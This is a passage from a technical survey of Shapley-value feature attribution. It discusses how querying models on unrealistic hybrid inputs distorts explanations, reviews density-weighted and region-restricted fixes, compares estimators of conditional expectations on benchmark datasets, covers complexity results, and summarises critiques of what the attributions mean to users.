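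A simpler simulation shows where the errors come from. The outcome was the first feature plus noise, and the second feature was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. Where there were data, the forests' output depended on the first feature, as it should. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the output also changed with the second feature. A tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a leaf. A leaf that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some data, along the first feature in some trees and along the second in others. The forest then averages outcomes from opposite ends of the data. Neural networks had a different problem. The predictions of a hundred networks trained on such data differed from one another much more in the empty corners than elsewhere.

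On real records of hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high under the forest's built-in permutation measure, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data before measuring its error. Extrapolation may not explain the whole difference, because a new forest can also use related features, such as the season, in place of the lost temperatures. The title of a 2021 version of the paper, with Zhou as a third author, includes their conclusion that variable importance requires at least one more model.

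These simulations measure importance against the formula that generated the data. That is the right standard for learning about the world, but defenders of the marginal expectation want to describe the forest, whose predictions do change with the second feature in the corners that contain no data.

Querying a model on inputs that do not occur can produce very large attributions. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports SHAP values for a regression that predicts Boston house prices from 13 features and their pairwise products. The regression explained about 92% of the variation in price on held-out houses. For one house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the property tax rate got an attribution of 448. The attributions had to add up to about −16.5, the difference between the prediction and the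 average price of about 22.5, so the other features must have received roughly −465 in total. The predictions used to compute these attributions included a price of −1,000.

Borgonovo and colleagues report that extrapolation had little effect overall for a random forest and a neural network trained on the same houses. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a price of −1,000, whereas a regression with product terms can. But in the neural network, one feature's importance was about 300% higher under unrestricted shuffling than under a method that kept the shuffled values realistic. Part of that gap would exist even without extrapolation, because the restricted method counts only the information a feature doesn't share with the others.

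Plotting the model's outputs on the hybrid inputs, as Borgonovo and colleagues did, is an easy way to find the worst cases, but it won't find all of them. When a and b both lie between 0 and 1, they look like ordinary outputs but can still move all the credit from one feature to the other.

### A bird's head created by a mask

Replacing part of an image can create a pattern that the model recognises. Wäldchen and colleagues reproduce an example in which four methods searched for the smallest set of pixels that would keep a network classifying a photograph as "bird" when random noise replaced the rest. All four selected pixels that form a bird's head that isn't in the original photograph.

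This can happen because the noise doesn't depend on the remaining pixels, so the outline of the chosen set stays visible and the network responds to its shape. If the chosen pixels were all black, filler drawn from the conditional distribution would probably be black around them too, and no head would appear.

A Shapley value averages over coalitions chosen without looking at the model's output, so a single mask that produces an odd output has less influence on it than on a search for the best mask, which favors such masks. An error that the network tends to make on many masked inputs is more serious. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, by Yeh and colleagues, describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any image with many random black pixels a dog. Blacking out pixels would then distort most of the scores used to explain a dog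 picture.

A common test of image explanations, which hides part of the picture and measures how much the output changes, has the same weakness. Searches like the one that drew the bird's head had scored far better than competing methods on this test. Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that an attribution can appear faithful only because the model fails on altered images.

### The case for querying the model anyway

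A model's behaviour on unusual inputs is still part of the model. If h receives its two features from two thermometers, a and b determine what happens when one thermometer fails, but the conditional attributions do not show this effect. People may also use a model on a population in which the old correlations no longer hold, or change one of their own features without changing the others. Janzing and colleagues' argument also applies here, since anyone who wants the effect of setting an input by hand must accept the combinations of inputs that result.

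This is a good reason to examine unusual inputs, but a weaker reason to average over them in an attribution. The marginal expectation weights hybrids by how often independent replacement produces them, which has little to do with how often they occur in use. It gives a pregnant man as much weight as a thermometer failure. It also combines a and b with the outputs on ordinary cases into a single number, so the models with a = b = 0 and a = b = 1 get the same attributions even though they respond to a failed thermometer in opposite ways. An engineer worried about failures would learn more from the model's outputs on (1,0) and (0,1).

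A classifier trained on partial inputs does not need hybrid inputs. For existing models, two proposals still set inputs by hand but limit the influence of unrealistic combinations.

### Weighting outputs by the density of the data

Yeh and colleagues start by requiring scores to be robust. Let p(x) be the density of the data at x, or the probability of x if the features are discrete. Suppose two models differ by at most ε/p(x) at every input x, so they nearly agree on common inputs but may differ widely on rare ones. The two models' scores for any coalition should differ by at most Tε, where T is a fixed number.

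Neither the marginal nor the conditional expectation meets this requirement. Under both, v(all features) equals f(x), and if the explained input is rare, f(x) can differ between the two models by as much as ε/p(x), which has no upper limit. Any v that meets the requirement for every input therefore cannot always assign f(x) to the full coalition.

Yeh and colleagues combine robustness with several other axioms. The score must be linear in both f and p, treat features alike if f and p do, and ignore a feature that affects neither f nor p. It may depend only on inputs that keep the known values, and with no features known, only on f and p at the baseline b. One characteristic function satisfies them all, the joint baseline:

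v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) × p(x_S, b_rest)

This applies the ordinary baseline method to the product of f and p. When the two features always agree, (1,0) and (0,1) have zero probability, so a and b drop out.

In the two-feature example with the baseline (0,0), the scores are 0 for the empty coalition, 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 for the first feature, 0 for the second and 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 for both. The attributions are

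φ₁ = ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 0.45 = 0.25

φ₂ = ½ × 0 + ½ × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.20

The second feature gets credit although f does not depend on it, so the method violates Sundararajan and Najmi's dummy axiom. It also does not satisfy efficiency in its usual form, because the attributions sum to f(x)p(x) − f(b)p(b) = 0.45, whereas those of the ordinary baseline method would sum to f(x) − f(b) = 1.

A larger drawback is that the attributions depend partly on how common the input is. Suppose a model outputs 1 for everyone, and we explain (1,1) against the baseline (1,0). Changing the second feature from 0 to 1 raises the product of the output and the input's probability from 0.05 to 0.45, so that feature gets an attribution of 0.4 even though the model's output never changes.

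*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, by Taufiq and colleagues, gives an example in which multiplying the model's output by the data density assigns all the credit to the wrong feature. Two independent features each follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and the model, f = exp(x₁²/2), uses only the first. The density is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2) × exp(−x₂²/2), so its product with f depends only on the second feature, and the first gets zero credit.

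#### Tests of the joint baseline

The method requires an estimate of p only for inputs that mix x with the baseline. Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to tell real cases from artificial ones. If the classifier gives an input probability C of being real, p is proportional to C/(1 − C). On an image dataset with 50 classes, the classifier took about 74 seconds to train, compared with 2,976 for a surrogate.

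Yeh and colleagues tested robustness on census data with two networks that predict whether a person has a high income. The networks made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases but responded to sex in opposite ways on unusual inputs. The attribution of sex changed sign between the two networks under both a fixed baseline and the marginal expectation. It fell by more than half under two estimates of the conditional expectation, and only slightly under the joint baseline. The comparison is not quite even, because for one of the conditional estimates they altered the surrogate instead of the model, which would not happen to a user who trains their own surrogate.

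On 50 images, they removed the pixels with the highest attributions first and measured the area under the curve of the remaining score, where lower is better.

| Method | Area for f × p | Area for f |
|---|---|---|
| Joint baseline | 0.207 | 0.549 |
| Fixed baseline | 0.270 | 0.504 |
| Surrogate | 0.348 | 0.556 |

The joint baseline did best at finding pixels that affect the product f × p, which is what it explains, but the ordinary baseline did better at finding pixels that affect the model's output. The second result is more relevant to most people who want to explain a prediction, though removing pixels also makes the images less realistic.

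### Restricting interventions to the data region

Taufiq and colleagues use the data only to decide which inputs count. They choose a region Z that contains the realistic inputs, and define

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z ]

If the intervention applies to the model's inputs, as in Janzing and colleagues' argument, this is the marginal expectation with the hybrids outside Z thrown away:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) × 1_Z(x_S, X_rest) ] / P( (x_S, X_rest) in Z )

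Here 1_Z is 1 for inputs in Z and 0 for others. Z can contain all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold, or be the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. In practice, a classifier can estimate which inputs belong to Z.

Every score is now an average of the model's outputs on inputs in Z, so if two models differ by at most δ there, their scores also differ by at most δ, however much the models differ elsewhere. Taufiq and colleagues also prove that no other distribution confined to Z is closer to the unrestricted interventional one. The explained input must lie in Z, so the method cannot explain predictions for inputs outside it.

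When the two features always agree, Z contains only (1,1) and (0,0), and the attributions are (0.25, 0.25). In the two-feature example, the attributions depend on whether Z includes the two combinations that each make up 5% of the data. If Z includes them, the attributions are the marginal ones, (0.5, 0). If Z excludes them, (1,1) is the only input in Z that matches the known value of either feature, so v({1}) = v({2}) = 1 and the attributions are again (0.25, 0.25). A small change in the density threshold can therefore move half of the credit to a feature the model ignores. Neither setting gives the conditional attributions, (0.3, 0.2).

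Linearity still holds. The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output inside Z, which is close to the usual total if Z holds nearly all the data. Features that f ignores are guaranteed zero attribution, a property Taufiq and colleagues call sensitivity, only if Z is a box, meaning that each feature has its own permitted range regardless of the others. The region {(1,1), (0,0)} is not a box, and a region that excludes unrealistic combinations of dependent features generally won't be one either, so the guarantee is missing in most of the cases where people would want to restrict the region. Taufiq and colleagues defend this by arguing that, inside Z, f gives the same outputs as a function that does use the feature. Symmetry also requires both the density and the region to treat the two features alike.

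#### Tests of the restriction

In one simulation, Taufiq and colleagues used the model f = x₁ and two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.85. With unrestricted interventional values, the first feature received more credit than the second for all 500 inputs. The second feature, which the model ignores, received more credit for 4% of inputs under the restricted method, for about 20% under a version of the joint baseline that averages over many baselines, and for more than 30% under the conditional expectation. Restriction therefore loses some accuracy, though only a little in this simulation.

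They then changed the function outside a region holding 99.9% of the data so that the second feature mattered there. That feature now ranked as most important for more than half of the inputs under the unrestricted method and for about 10% under the restricted one, the lowest share of any method. In theory, the restricted values should not have changed, so the increase from 4% probably comes from errors in estimating the region or the scores.

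Two tests used real data, one on criminal defendants and the other on crime rates in American communities. The models in both tests depended on one known feature for inputs inside Z and on other features for inputs outside it. The restricted method ranked the known feature first in most cases and never ranked the other features first. Unrestricted interventional values, the averaged joint baseline and a surrogate for the conditional expectation all ranked the other features first more often than the known one.

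The developers of the method ran these tests, and in the tests on real data they used the same region to define the models' behaviour and to compute the explanations. A user with an ordinary model has to guess where its behaviour becomes unreliable. A region that is too large includes inputs for which the model's output is meaningless, while one that is too small excludes most hybrids. In the extreme case, the explained input is the only one left whenever any feature is known, and all features get equal credit, as they do when no other row in a dataset matches the known values.

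## How accurately and at what cost partial inputs can be scored

Once v is defined, the computed attributions can still be wrong for two reasons. First, the program may score only some of the coalitions, which causes sampling error. Taking four times as many samples roughly halves this error. Second, the program may estimate the scores incorrectly. If its estimate of v({2}) in the two-feature example is 0.1 too high, the second feature gets 0.05 too much credit, however many orders of arrival the program averages.

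A fixed baseline gives v exactly, and the marginal expectation has error only from using a limited number of background rows. The accuracy of an estimated conditional expectation is much harder to check because the true value is unknown.

### Simulations with a known answer

One way to test an estimate of v is to use simulated data. Olsen and colleagues drew eight features from a Gaussian distribution and set the correlation between neighbouring features to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. They trained models on 1,000 cases and explained the predictions for 250 others. Because they knew the distribution, they could draw the missing features from it as often as they liked and compute the true conditional Shapley values almost exactly. They scored all 254 coalitions between the empty and the full one, so any difference from the true values came from the estimate of v and not from sampling coalitions.

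When the explained model was linear and the features were dependent, fitting a separate linear regression for each coalition did best. After Olsen and colleagues added two products of features to the model, the same method did poorly, because a linear regression can't represent a product. In most of the other simulations, the methods that assume Gaussian data did best, but they had an advantage because the data were Gaussian. When the features followed a skewed distribution with extreme values, VAEAC usually came second to a method that assumed the correct skewed distribution.

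Independent replacement, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, was accurate when the features were uncorrelated but often the worst method when their correlation was 0.9. It did relatively better with only 100 training cases. With so little data, estimating how the features depend on each other can add about as much error as it removes.

### Real data and the part of the gap that no method can remove

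The true v is unknown for real data, so researchers average the squared gap between the estimated v(S) and f(x) over test cases and coalitions, as Frye and colleagues did to evaluate their surrogate.

Write v̂(S) for the estimate and v(S) for the true conditional expectation. The average squared gap splits into two parts, just as the training loss of a regression does:

mean (f − v̂)² = mean (v − v̂)² + mean (f − v)²

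The first term on the right is the estimation error. The second, which no method can reduce, is the spread of the model's outputs among cases with the same values for the known features.

In the two-feature example, knowing the first feature leaves no uncertainty about the output, and knowing only the second leaves a spread of 0.09, so the average over the two coalitions is 0.045. Suppose a method scores {1} perfectly but may score {2} with an error, which is the same whether the second feature is 1 or 0.

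| Estimate of v({2}) when the second feature is 1 | Estimation error | Unavoidable part | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.045 | 0.125 |

With real data, we can observe only the last column. Gaps of 0.050 and 0.065 show which method is better, but not that its estimation error is a quarter of the other's, or how close either method is to the truth.

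The estimate of 0.5 in the last row equals the marginal expectation, which is not meant to match the conditional expectation. A poor result for independent replacement on this test is therefore not evidence against marginal Shapley values.

The test also evaluates v rather than the attributions, and errors in v can cancel when the attributions are computed. If a method overestimates every coalition except the empty and full ones by the same amount, each feature gains that amount when it is added first and loses it when it is added last. These effects cancel, so the Shapley values don't change even though the squared gap gets worse. In simulations where Olsen and colleagues could compute both measures, methods with a small gap tended to have accurate Shapley values, though the two rankings differed slightly.

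### Comparing methods on four datasets

Olsen and colleagues applied this test to models of abalone (a shellfish) age, diabetes progression, red wine quality, and the probability that a person earns more than $50,000. Olsen and Christensen later added TabPFN, using the same data and explained models. TabPFN is a network trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial datasets. It receives a table of cases with known outputs, together with the new cases, and predicts the new outputs without further training. To score a coalition S, one gives it only the columns in S, with the outputs of f as the target.

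The table gives the squared gap for selected methods. The projection pursuit regressions add up smooth curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the features. The TabPFN results are for the variant also trained on real datasets, averaged over eight passes.

| Method | Abalone (8 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Income (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent replacement | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
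| VAEAC | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.581 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Neural surrogate | 1.192 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Separate TabPFN predictions | 1.142 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

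The abalone measurements have an average correlation of 0.89, which explains why independent replacement is so far from the conditional expectation on this data. Apart from chance variation in the test cases, the unavoidable part of the gap is at most 1.142, the gap for TabPFN. VAEAC's estimation error is therefore at least 1.180 − 1.142 = 0.038, which corresponds to a typical error in v(S) of about 0.2 in the model's units. The same calculation for independent replacement gives a typical distance of at least 2.8 from the conditional expectation.

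Olsen and Christensen point out that TabPFN took about 4 minutes on the abalone data and VAEAC about 12 hours. These times aren't directly comparable, because they ran TabPFN on a graphics processor and the VAEAC figure is processor time on a laptop. VAEAC is also a slow method, and the projection pursuit regressions reached a score of 1.185 in less than 4 minutes on the same laptop. TabPFN's advantage on these data is therefore a slightly better score at a similar speed.

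On the diabetes data, TabPFN's 0.125 is barely better than the 0.126 of ordinary linear regressions, which took two seconds. The explained model was a form of linear regression and the features were roughly Gaussian, so the conditional expectation was probably close to linear.

Separate random forests were clearly the best method on the wine data, where the explained model was also a random forest. Compared with independent replacement, they lowered the gap by 0.074, while TabPFN lowered it by only 0.016, about a fifth as much. For wine, this makes it hard to accept Olsen and Christensen's claim that TabPFN is only marginally worse where it isn't the best method. They explain the result by saying that a forest's predictions change in jumps, which TabPFN reproduces less well than smooth changes. This explanation agrees with the advice of Olsen and colleagues to use a regression similar in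 form to the explained model. TabPFN needed only half an hour, though, compared with more than nine hours for the forests.

On the income data, the separate boosted trees had the lowest gap but took 35 days of processor time, because 14 features require 16,382 regressions. VAEAC did almost as well in five and a half days. TabPFN took about three days with eight passes and 11 hours with one, and both versions scored 0.029. The test set had only 162 people, so a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 between methods means little.

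#### Blank columns

TabPFN accepts missing values, so it could in principle score every coalition from a single table, with complete rows as examples and the missing features left blank in the case being explained. Olsen and Christensen tried this, and it failed. One version had a gap of 6.100 on the abalone data and 0.404 on the diabetes data, about twice the gap for independent replacement. They suspect this happened because the artificial datasets used to train TabPFN rarely had whole columns missing.

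Adding blanks to the example rows as well solved most of the problem. Also using a separate table for each coalition size reduced the gap on the abalone data to 1.175. So a model that accepts blanks gives the conditional expectation for them only if its examples or training data contain the same pattern of blanks.

#### Surrogates or separate regressions

In 2022, a single surrogate for all coalitions looked like the most promising way to estimate the conditional expectation, because Frye and colleagues had found it more accurate than a generative model. These later comparisons give less reason for confidence. On the abalone data, the surrogate had a larger gap than separate models, both with boosted trees (1.348 versus 1.213) and with projection pursuit (1.538 versus 1.185).

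On the income data, both neural surrogates were further from the conditional expectation than independent replacement was. The one modelled on Frye and colleagues' design had a gap of 0.085, compared with 0.027 for VAEAC. Frye and colleagues had also used abalone and census data, but explained different models and tuned their networks differently. The reversal suggests that a surrogate's accuracy depends heavily on how well it is trained.

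However, the comparisons stop at 14 features. With 30 features, fitting a separate regression for each coalition would require more than a billion models, and the images in earlier experiments had 196 patches. For problems of that size, a surrogate or a generative model may be the only practical choice, regardless of how the methods compare on small tables. Even a surrogate would have to be trained on a sample of the coalitions. Olsen and colleagues tried to build the full training table for the income data, with one row for every person and coalition, but its 491 million rows did not fit in the computer's memory.

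### Paying before or after

When it scores inputs, a sampling method has to run f on every completed input. With 250 cases, 254 coalitions per case and 250 draws per coalition, Olsen and colleagues needed 15.9 million runs, which took about 3 seconds for a linear model and 35 minutes for a model built from smooth curves. A regression needs f only once per training row, but it has to be fitted before it can score anything.

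In one simulation with the slower model, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions, or about 9 seconds each. The projection pursuit regressions took 99 seconds to fit and then half a second to explain all 250, so they were faster overall for more than about 11 predictions. Fitting regressions in advance would therefore suit a bank that must explain every loan decision, but probably not a researcher explaining one odd prediction.

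### When exact values are out of reach

Faster hardware reduces these times, but some attributions have no known fast algorithm. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the input, such as the square or the cube. No such algorithm is known for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

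Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, began with independent features, for which the marginal and conditional expectations are the same, and proved that computing the Shapley values is then exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows from efficiency, since the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average and anyone who has them can therefore work out the average.

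The other direction is more surprising, because there are 2^d coalitions. Let each feature take its value from x with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draw it from its own distribution. This amounts to choosing a coalition at random, so the average output is a weighted average of v over all coalitions. Multiplied by (1 + z)^d, it becomes a polynomial in z:

v(∅) + z × (sum of v over coalitions of size 1) + z² × (sum over coalitions of size 2) + …

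Suppose that in the two-feature example the features were independent. The first feature would then be 1 with probability (0.5 + z)/(1 + z), and since f copies this feature, the polynomial is

(0.5 + z)(1 + z) = 0.5 + 1.5z + z²

This gives v(∅) = 0.5, v({1}) + v({2}) = 1.5 and v({1,2}) = 1, which are the correct sums. A program that can compute only averages can find the coefficients by trying d + 1 values of z and solving the resulting equations. It does this twice to get one feature's credit, with that feature fixed at each of its two values. These sums are enough to compute the credit because the Shapley formula weights coalitions only by their size.

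When features are independent, Shapley values are tractable for linear regressions and decision trees because these models' average outputs are easy to compute. Computing Shapley values is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units. In logistic regression, the difficulty comes from converting a weighted sum into a probability. Explaining the log-odds instead avoids this, because the log-odds are the weighted sum.

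Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, credit Arenas and colleagues with another tractable case, which covers certain logical circuits with independent inputs. In these circuits, the inputs to an AND gate share no features, and at most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time. A program can therefore compute probabilities by multiplying at the AND gates and adding at the OR gates.

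#### Dependent features

When features are dependent, the conditional expectation is intractable even in simple cases. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this for trivial classifiers when the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which features are independent within each class. They also proved that the problem is #P-hard when the distribution is the dataset itself. No change to path-dependent TreeSHAP can therefore make it compute exact conditional values in polynomial time, unless a #P-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

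When the distribution is a dataset, each score v(S) is easy to compute because it is the model's average output over the rows that match the input on the features in S. The Shapley value is harder to compute because it sums over exponentially many coalitions, and there is no general shortcut for that sum. Interventional TreeSHAP provides one for the marginal expectation of a tree.

Marzouk and colleagues show that conditional Shapley values can be harder to compute than marginal ones. For linear regressions, decision trees and sums of trees, baseline and marginal values are tractable even when the features follow a hidden Markov model, which generates them one after another from an unobserved state. These distributions include independent features and any finite dataset. For the same models, computing conditional values is NP-hard when the distribution is a dataset and #P-hard when it is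 a hidden Markov model.

The marginal expectation loses its advantage for other kinds of model. If an ensemble of trees outputs the class with the most votes instead of a sum, even baseline Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, because a program can no longer use linearity to treat the trees one at a time. Marzouk and colleagues also prove that Shapley values, including baseline ones, are hard to compute for several kinds of neural network.

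These results concern exact values in the worst case. People can still approximate a marginal Shapley value by sampling, and can calculate exact values for a model with only ten features. The main practical consequence is that users of large neural networks should expect estimates, whichever v they choose.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

Most programs that compute conditional Shapley values don't supply a margin of error. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) constructs confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a whole population. Here, the worth of a coalition is how much it reduces the squared gap between f(x) and v(S), and the Shapley formula divides the total reduction among the features.

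In the two-feature example, the squared gap is 0.25 with nothing known, 0.09 with only the second feature known, and 0 once the first is known. The first feature's importance is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.09 = 0.17, and the second's is ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0 = 0.08.

Estimating the squared gap from random draws biases it upward, because the average of a few draws is noisy and squaring makes the noise positive, so it doesn't average out. With 20 draws, this bias is 5% of the spread in the model's outputs. Gnasso instead divides the draws into two halves, computes the gap from each, and multiplies the two gaps. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it adds zero to the product on average. The method then averages the products over the rows of the dataset and uses the variation between rows to set the width of the interval.

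Gnasso tested 95% intervals on simulated datasets of 500 rows with five features. When the features were independent, the intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When two of the features had a correlation of 0.9, coverage for those two fell to 73% and 68%. Larger samples didn't help, because the method still underestimated how much its results varied. In another simulation, the method assumed the wrong kind of dependence between two features, and their intervals contained the true importance 80% and 88% of the time.

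The intervals are therefore most reliable for independent features, where conditional and marginal values are the same and the harder calculation is unnecessary. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the whole group, or estimating the margin of error by resampling the data. But at a correlation of 0.6, the intervals for one of the two features succeeded only 78% of the time, so users should probably be cautious well below 0.9.

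Gnasso credits Whitehouse and colleagues with similar intervals for marginal values, also for summaries over a population. Neither helps a person judge how far to trust the explanation of their own loan decision. An interval for one person's attribution would have to give most weight to the few rows that resemble that person. Gnasso avoids such intervals because they would miss the true value too often in samples of ordinary size.

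## Whether the resulting values answer users' questions

Even if a program calculates every v(S) exactly, the Shapley values may not give people the information they want about a prediction. Several critics make this objection, and a better way to fill in missing features would not resolve it.

### Additive shares and joint effects

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional expectations a catch-22 because each has serious problems. But their other objections apply even when the features are independent and the two expectations are equal.

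Shapley values can be the same for two inputs even when the model responds very differently to changes in them. Suppose a model multiplies its d features, which are independent and have mean zero. If any feature is missing, the expected product is zero, so v(S) is zero for every coalition except the full one, and each feature gets f(x)/d. With two features, the inputs (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both give an output of 1, so each feature gets 0.5. At (10, 0.1), adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 0.1, and adding 1 to the second raises it by 10. At (1, 1), adding 1 to either feature raises the output by 1.

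Kumar and colleagues compare Shapley values with a cruder rule, which gives no credit to features that never affect the output and divides the credit equally among the others. That rule satisfies every Shapley axiom except linearity. It would be useless for a linear model, because every feature with any effect would get the same credit. They argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative when a model multiplies its features together. The comparison is fair for pure products, but most models also have effects that belong to single features, and Shapley values do credit each of those effects to its own feature.

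They also doubt that people ask the question that Shapley values answer. Research on everyday explanation suggests that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another specific thing. Shapley values based on the data explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average. In the two-feature example, that means explaining why the output is 1 rather than 0.5, which the model never outputs. A fixed baseline of (0,0) gives a more natural contrast, between outputs of 1 and 0.

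Another of their examples concerns a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People asked about a beetle with both mutations tend to cite the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Relative to a beetle with neither mutation, at a temperature where long wings can't grow, the Shapley formula gives the temperature 2/3 of the credit and each mutation 1/6. The formula therefore ranks the temperature first, as people do, but it also gives the mutations a third of the credit, which people would leave out.

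Studies of actual users are less encouraging than the quiz experiment, in which people divided money much as the Shapley value does. Kumar and colleagues cite Kaur and colleagues (2020), who found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. They also cite Weerts and colleagues (2019), who found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. A SHAP chart shows the final shares but not the coalition scores, which participants in the quiz experiment were given.

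### What happens if a feature changes

Someone refused a loan will probably read a positive attribution as advice to increase that feature. Kumar and colleagues show that this reading can be wrong, using the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose only feature x follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the attribution for a person with x = 1 is 2, even though raising x would lower the output.

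Two other models give this person the same attribution:

| Model | Output at 1 | Average output | Attribution | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 2 − (x − 1)² | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 4x − 2x³ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.14 | 1.74 |

With one feature, the only coalitions are the empty one and the full one, so there is no partial input to score. Any method whose attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output must assign the feature a value of 2 in all three models.

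Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). As Sarpong and Commey summarize it, no attribution method can satisfy all three of linearity, completeness (another name for efficiency) and a criterion of faithfulness to the model. The table illustrates the conflict if faithfulness means showing how the model responds to a small change. Suppose a user applies a rule to the attribution to decide whether raising x will raise the output. The rule must give the same answer for the first and third models, so it is right about one and wrong about the other. If the two models are equally likely, the rule does no better than random guessing.

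The same argument works with many features. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its function's output minus that function's average, which doesn't determine the function's slope at x. The argument requires models flexible enough to change slope near the input. If the user knows that the model is linear, for example, an attribution of 2 at x = 1 with an average x of 0 implies a slope of 2.

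Choosing a desirable baseline doesn't remove the difficulty. In the earlier loan tree, with a low-income, high-debt applicant as the baseline, the Shapley values were 7 for income and 3 for debts. But changing only the income to its baseline value would lower the score by 10, and changing only the debts would lower it by 6. The Shapley formula includes each of these effects in an average, which need not equal the effect of any one change. Someone who wants to know the effect of a change can run the model on the changed input.

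### Credit for a feature that no minimal explanation needs

In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would end the guarantee. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

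One of their examples is a classifier with four binary features:

- If the third feature is 0, the output is 1 only when the first and second are both 1.
- If the third feature is 1 and the fourth is 0, the output copies the first feature.
- If the third and fourth features are both 1, the output copies the second feature.

The input to explain is (0,0,1,1), for which the output is 0. Fixing the first two features at 0 guarantees this output, and so does fixing the second at 0 and the fourth at 1. These are the only minimal sets that do, so the third feature, which is in neither, is irrelevant and the other three are relevant.

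Huang and Marques-Silva assume a uniform distribution, in which all 16 inputs are equally likely. The features are then independent, so the marginal and conditional expectations are equal. The average output is 0.375 with nothing known. Learning that the third feature is 1 raises the average by 0.125 if at most one other feature is known, and by 0.25 if exactly the first and fourth are known. In the remaining cases the known features already guarantee an output of 0, and the third adds nothing. Its Shapley value is

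φ₃ = ¼ × 0.125 + 1/12 × (3 × 0.125) + 1/12 × 0.25 = 0.083

The fourth feature raises the average by 0.125 when it joins the first feature, and by 0.25 when it joins the first and third. It lowers the average by the same amounts when the second feature replaces the first in those coalitions, and doesn't change the average when it joins any other coalition. These effects cancel, so the fourth feature gets a Shapley value of zero even though it is relevant, while an irrelevant feature gets 0.083. The first and second features get −0.125 and −0.333.

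Using a fixed baseline doesn't help here. With (1,1,0,0) as the baseline, the third feature gets 1/6 and the fourth again gets zero.

#### An error or another kind of relevance

These Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom, even in the version that applies to the model. The classifier uses the third feature. For example, changing that feature from 0 to 1 in the input (1,0,0,0) changes the output from 0 to 1. Its credit of 0.083 correctly reflects that learning its value raises the expected output. The fourth feature's credit of zero is also correct, because its effects in opposite directions cancel out. Logical relevance concerns which features guarantee a prediction, while the Shapley value of this game measures how much each feature changes an average. The example proves that the two can differ without showing a mistake in either.

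Huang and Marques-Silva make a stronger argument about how readers will interpret Shapley values. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko as saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets no credit. Many readers would take this to mean the specific prediction they are looking at. To change the output for (0,0,1,1), one can change the second feature, or the first and fourth together. Changing the third is never necessary. A person who used the Shapley values to decide what to examine would wrongly look at the third feature before the fourth.

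Such functions provably exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. In another example, an irrelevant feature gets the largest attribution. The feature acts as a switch that must be on for the output to be 1. Knowing that it is on therefore raises the expected output, even though the other three features already guarantee an output of 0.

The proofs give little information about how often this happens. Huang and Marques-Silva show that at least about 2^(2^(n−1)) of the 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n features have Shapley values that give credit to an irrelevant feature. With four features, that is about 250 out of 65,536, and the proportion falls quickly as n grows. They call the bound loose, so the true proportion may be much higher. Even the true proportion would not show how often this happens in trained models, which are not a random sample of Boolean functions.

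The fourth feature's value of zero also depends on the distribution. If the features are still independent, but the first is 1 with probability p and the second is 1 with probability q, the fourth feature's value is (q − p)/6, which is zero only when p and q are equal.

### Replacing the characteristic function

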